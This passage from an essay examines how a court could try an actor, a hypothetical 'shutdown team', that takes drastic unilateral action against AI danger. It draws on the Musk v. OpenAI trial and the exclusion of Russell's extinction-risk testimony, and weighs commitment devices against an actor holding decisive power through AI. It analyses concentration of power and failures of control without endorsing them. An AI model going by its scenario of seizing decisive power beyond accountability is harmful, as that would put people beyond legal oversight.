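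Local News Matters reported that at a pretrial hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell put the risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years. Over the decade, that comes to between 10% and 26%. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and would prejudice the jurors by making them worry about themselves and their families.

On 30 April 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred testimony about extinction and catastrophe. She accepted that AI carries risks, but said the trial was about a charitable trust, not AI safety. NTD reported her adding that a federal court might one day hold a trial on AI's dangers. Russell could still tell the jury about discrimination, job losses and misinformation. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* quoted him as saying that the first company to build AI more capable than people would have a very big advantage.

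OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and that the judge accepted its advisory verdict. So the verdict did not settle anything about the danger either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk would appeal.

If the shutdown team pleaded necessity, Gonzalez Rogers's main reason would not apply, because the danger would be the central issue. Another judge allowed Russell to testify for Wynd Kaufmyn, which suggests that courts have no general objection to him. But Gonzalez Rogers also said that he could discuss the risks she had found credible, so relevance may not have been her only concern. A judge in the shutdown case could let experts explain how the system behaved in tests and why that worried them, without letting them present a guess as a measured probability. The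 developer could call experts who disagreed.

Prejudice would be much harder to deal with. If the team is telling the truth, it saved the life of every juror and the judge, so moving the trial to another city would not help. A panel of judges would be no more neutral, but unlike a jury it would have to publish its reasons, which others could check for signs of fear or gratitude.

### Making the promise harder to break

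An actor could lodge its evidence with independent bodies in several countries before acting. The file should include its doubts, the alternatives it rejected and the number of deaths it expected. This would stop the actor from improving its story afterwards, although a dishonest team could prepare a misleading file. The record would survive even if the actor gained decisive power, since those bodies could keep their copies without its cooperation. But if the file is sealed, no one can object in time. If the people holding it could read it beforehand, they might find a mistake or feel obliged to call the police.

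Handing over or destroying the actor's capabilities deals more directly with the problem of enforcement, because it makes the court stronger than the defendant again. Whoever received the capabilities would hold that power, so dividing them among several institutions would be safer. Destruction is hard to verify, since a copy of a program can be kept anywhere. Chips are easier to count, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention location checks and inspections of computing centres as ways for states to monitor one another. An actor whose AI was holding back every dangerous project could also argue that destroying the AI would bring the danger back.

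A fixed end date would let everyone see when the actor had broken its word. This could help against the shutdown team, because police could act on the day the team refused to let the centres reopen. But an actor that no one could remove would announce a new date.

Letting the people affected choose the judges would make a trial fairer, though it would not bring an unwilling defendant to court. The ICC's members elect its 18 judges by a two-thirds majority, and no two may come from the same country. A tribunal for the shutdown could borrow those rules and give the countries where people died a larger say. Its members should choose the judges before anyone acts, so that the actor cannot reject them after seeing who they are.

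Waiving immunity has similar limits. A state outside the ICC can accept its jurisdiction by lodging a declaration under article 12, but only for the crimes the court can try. Acceptance can remain binding after a government changes its mind. The Philippines left the court in 2019, while Duterte was president, and the court is now trying him over killings from before the departure. An American president probably could not waive immunity in advance, since the Supreme Court said that the immunity protects the presidency and not the person. The shutdown team has no immunity to waive, but its members could promise not to fight extradition.

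The end date, the chosen judges and the waiver all fail against an actor with decisive power, because each needs someone who can make the actor comply. A handover also fails if the actor decides when it happens. A handover could work only if the actor never held the power alone, for instance because several independent institutions had to approve each continued use of the system. The actor would have to accept this arrangement before becoming strong enough to refuse it, which would be close to asking for permission.

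In *Trump v. United States*, the government assured the justices that prosecutors would not bring baseless cases against former presidents. The majority replied that it would not decide an important constitutional question based on a promise of good faith. People have at least as much reason to reject such a promise from someone no court could punish for breaking it.
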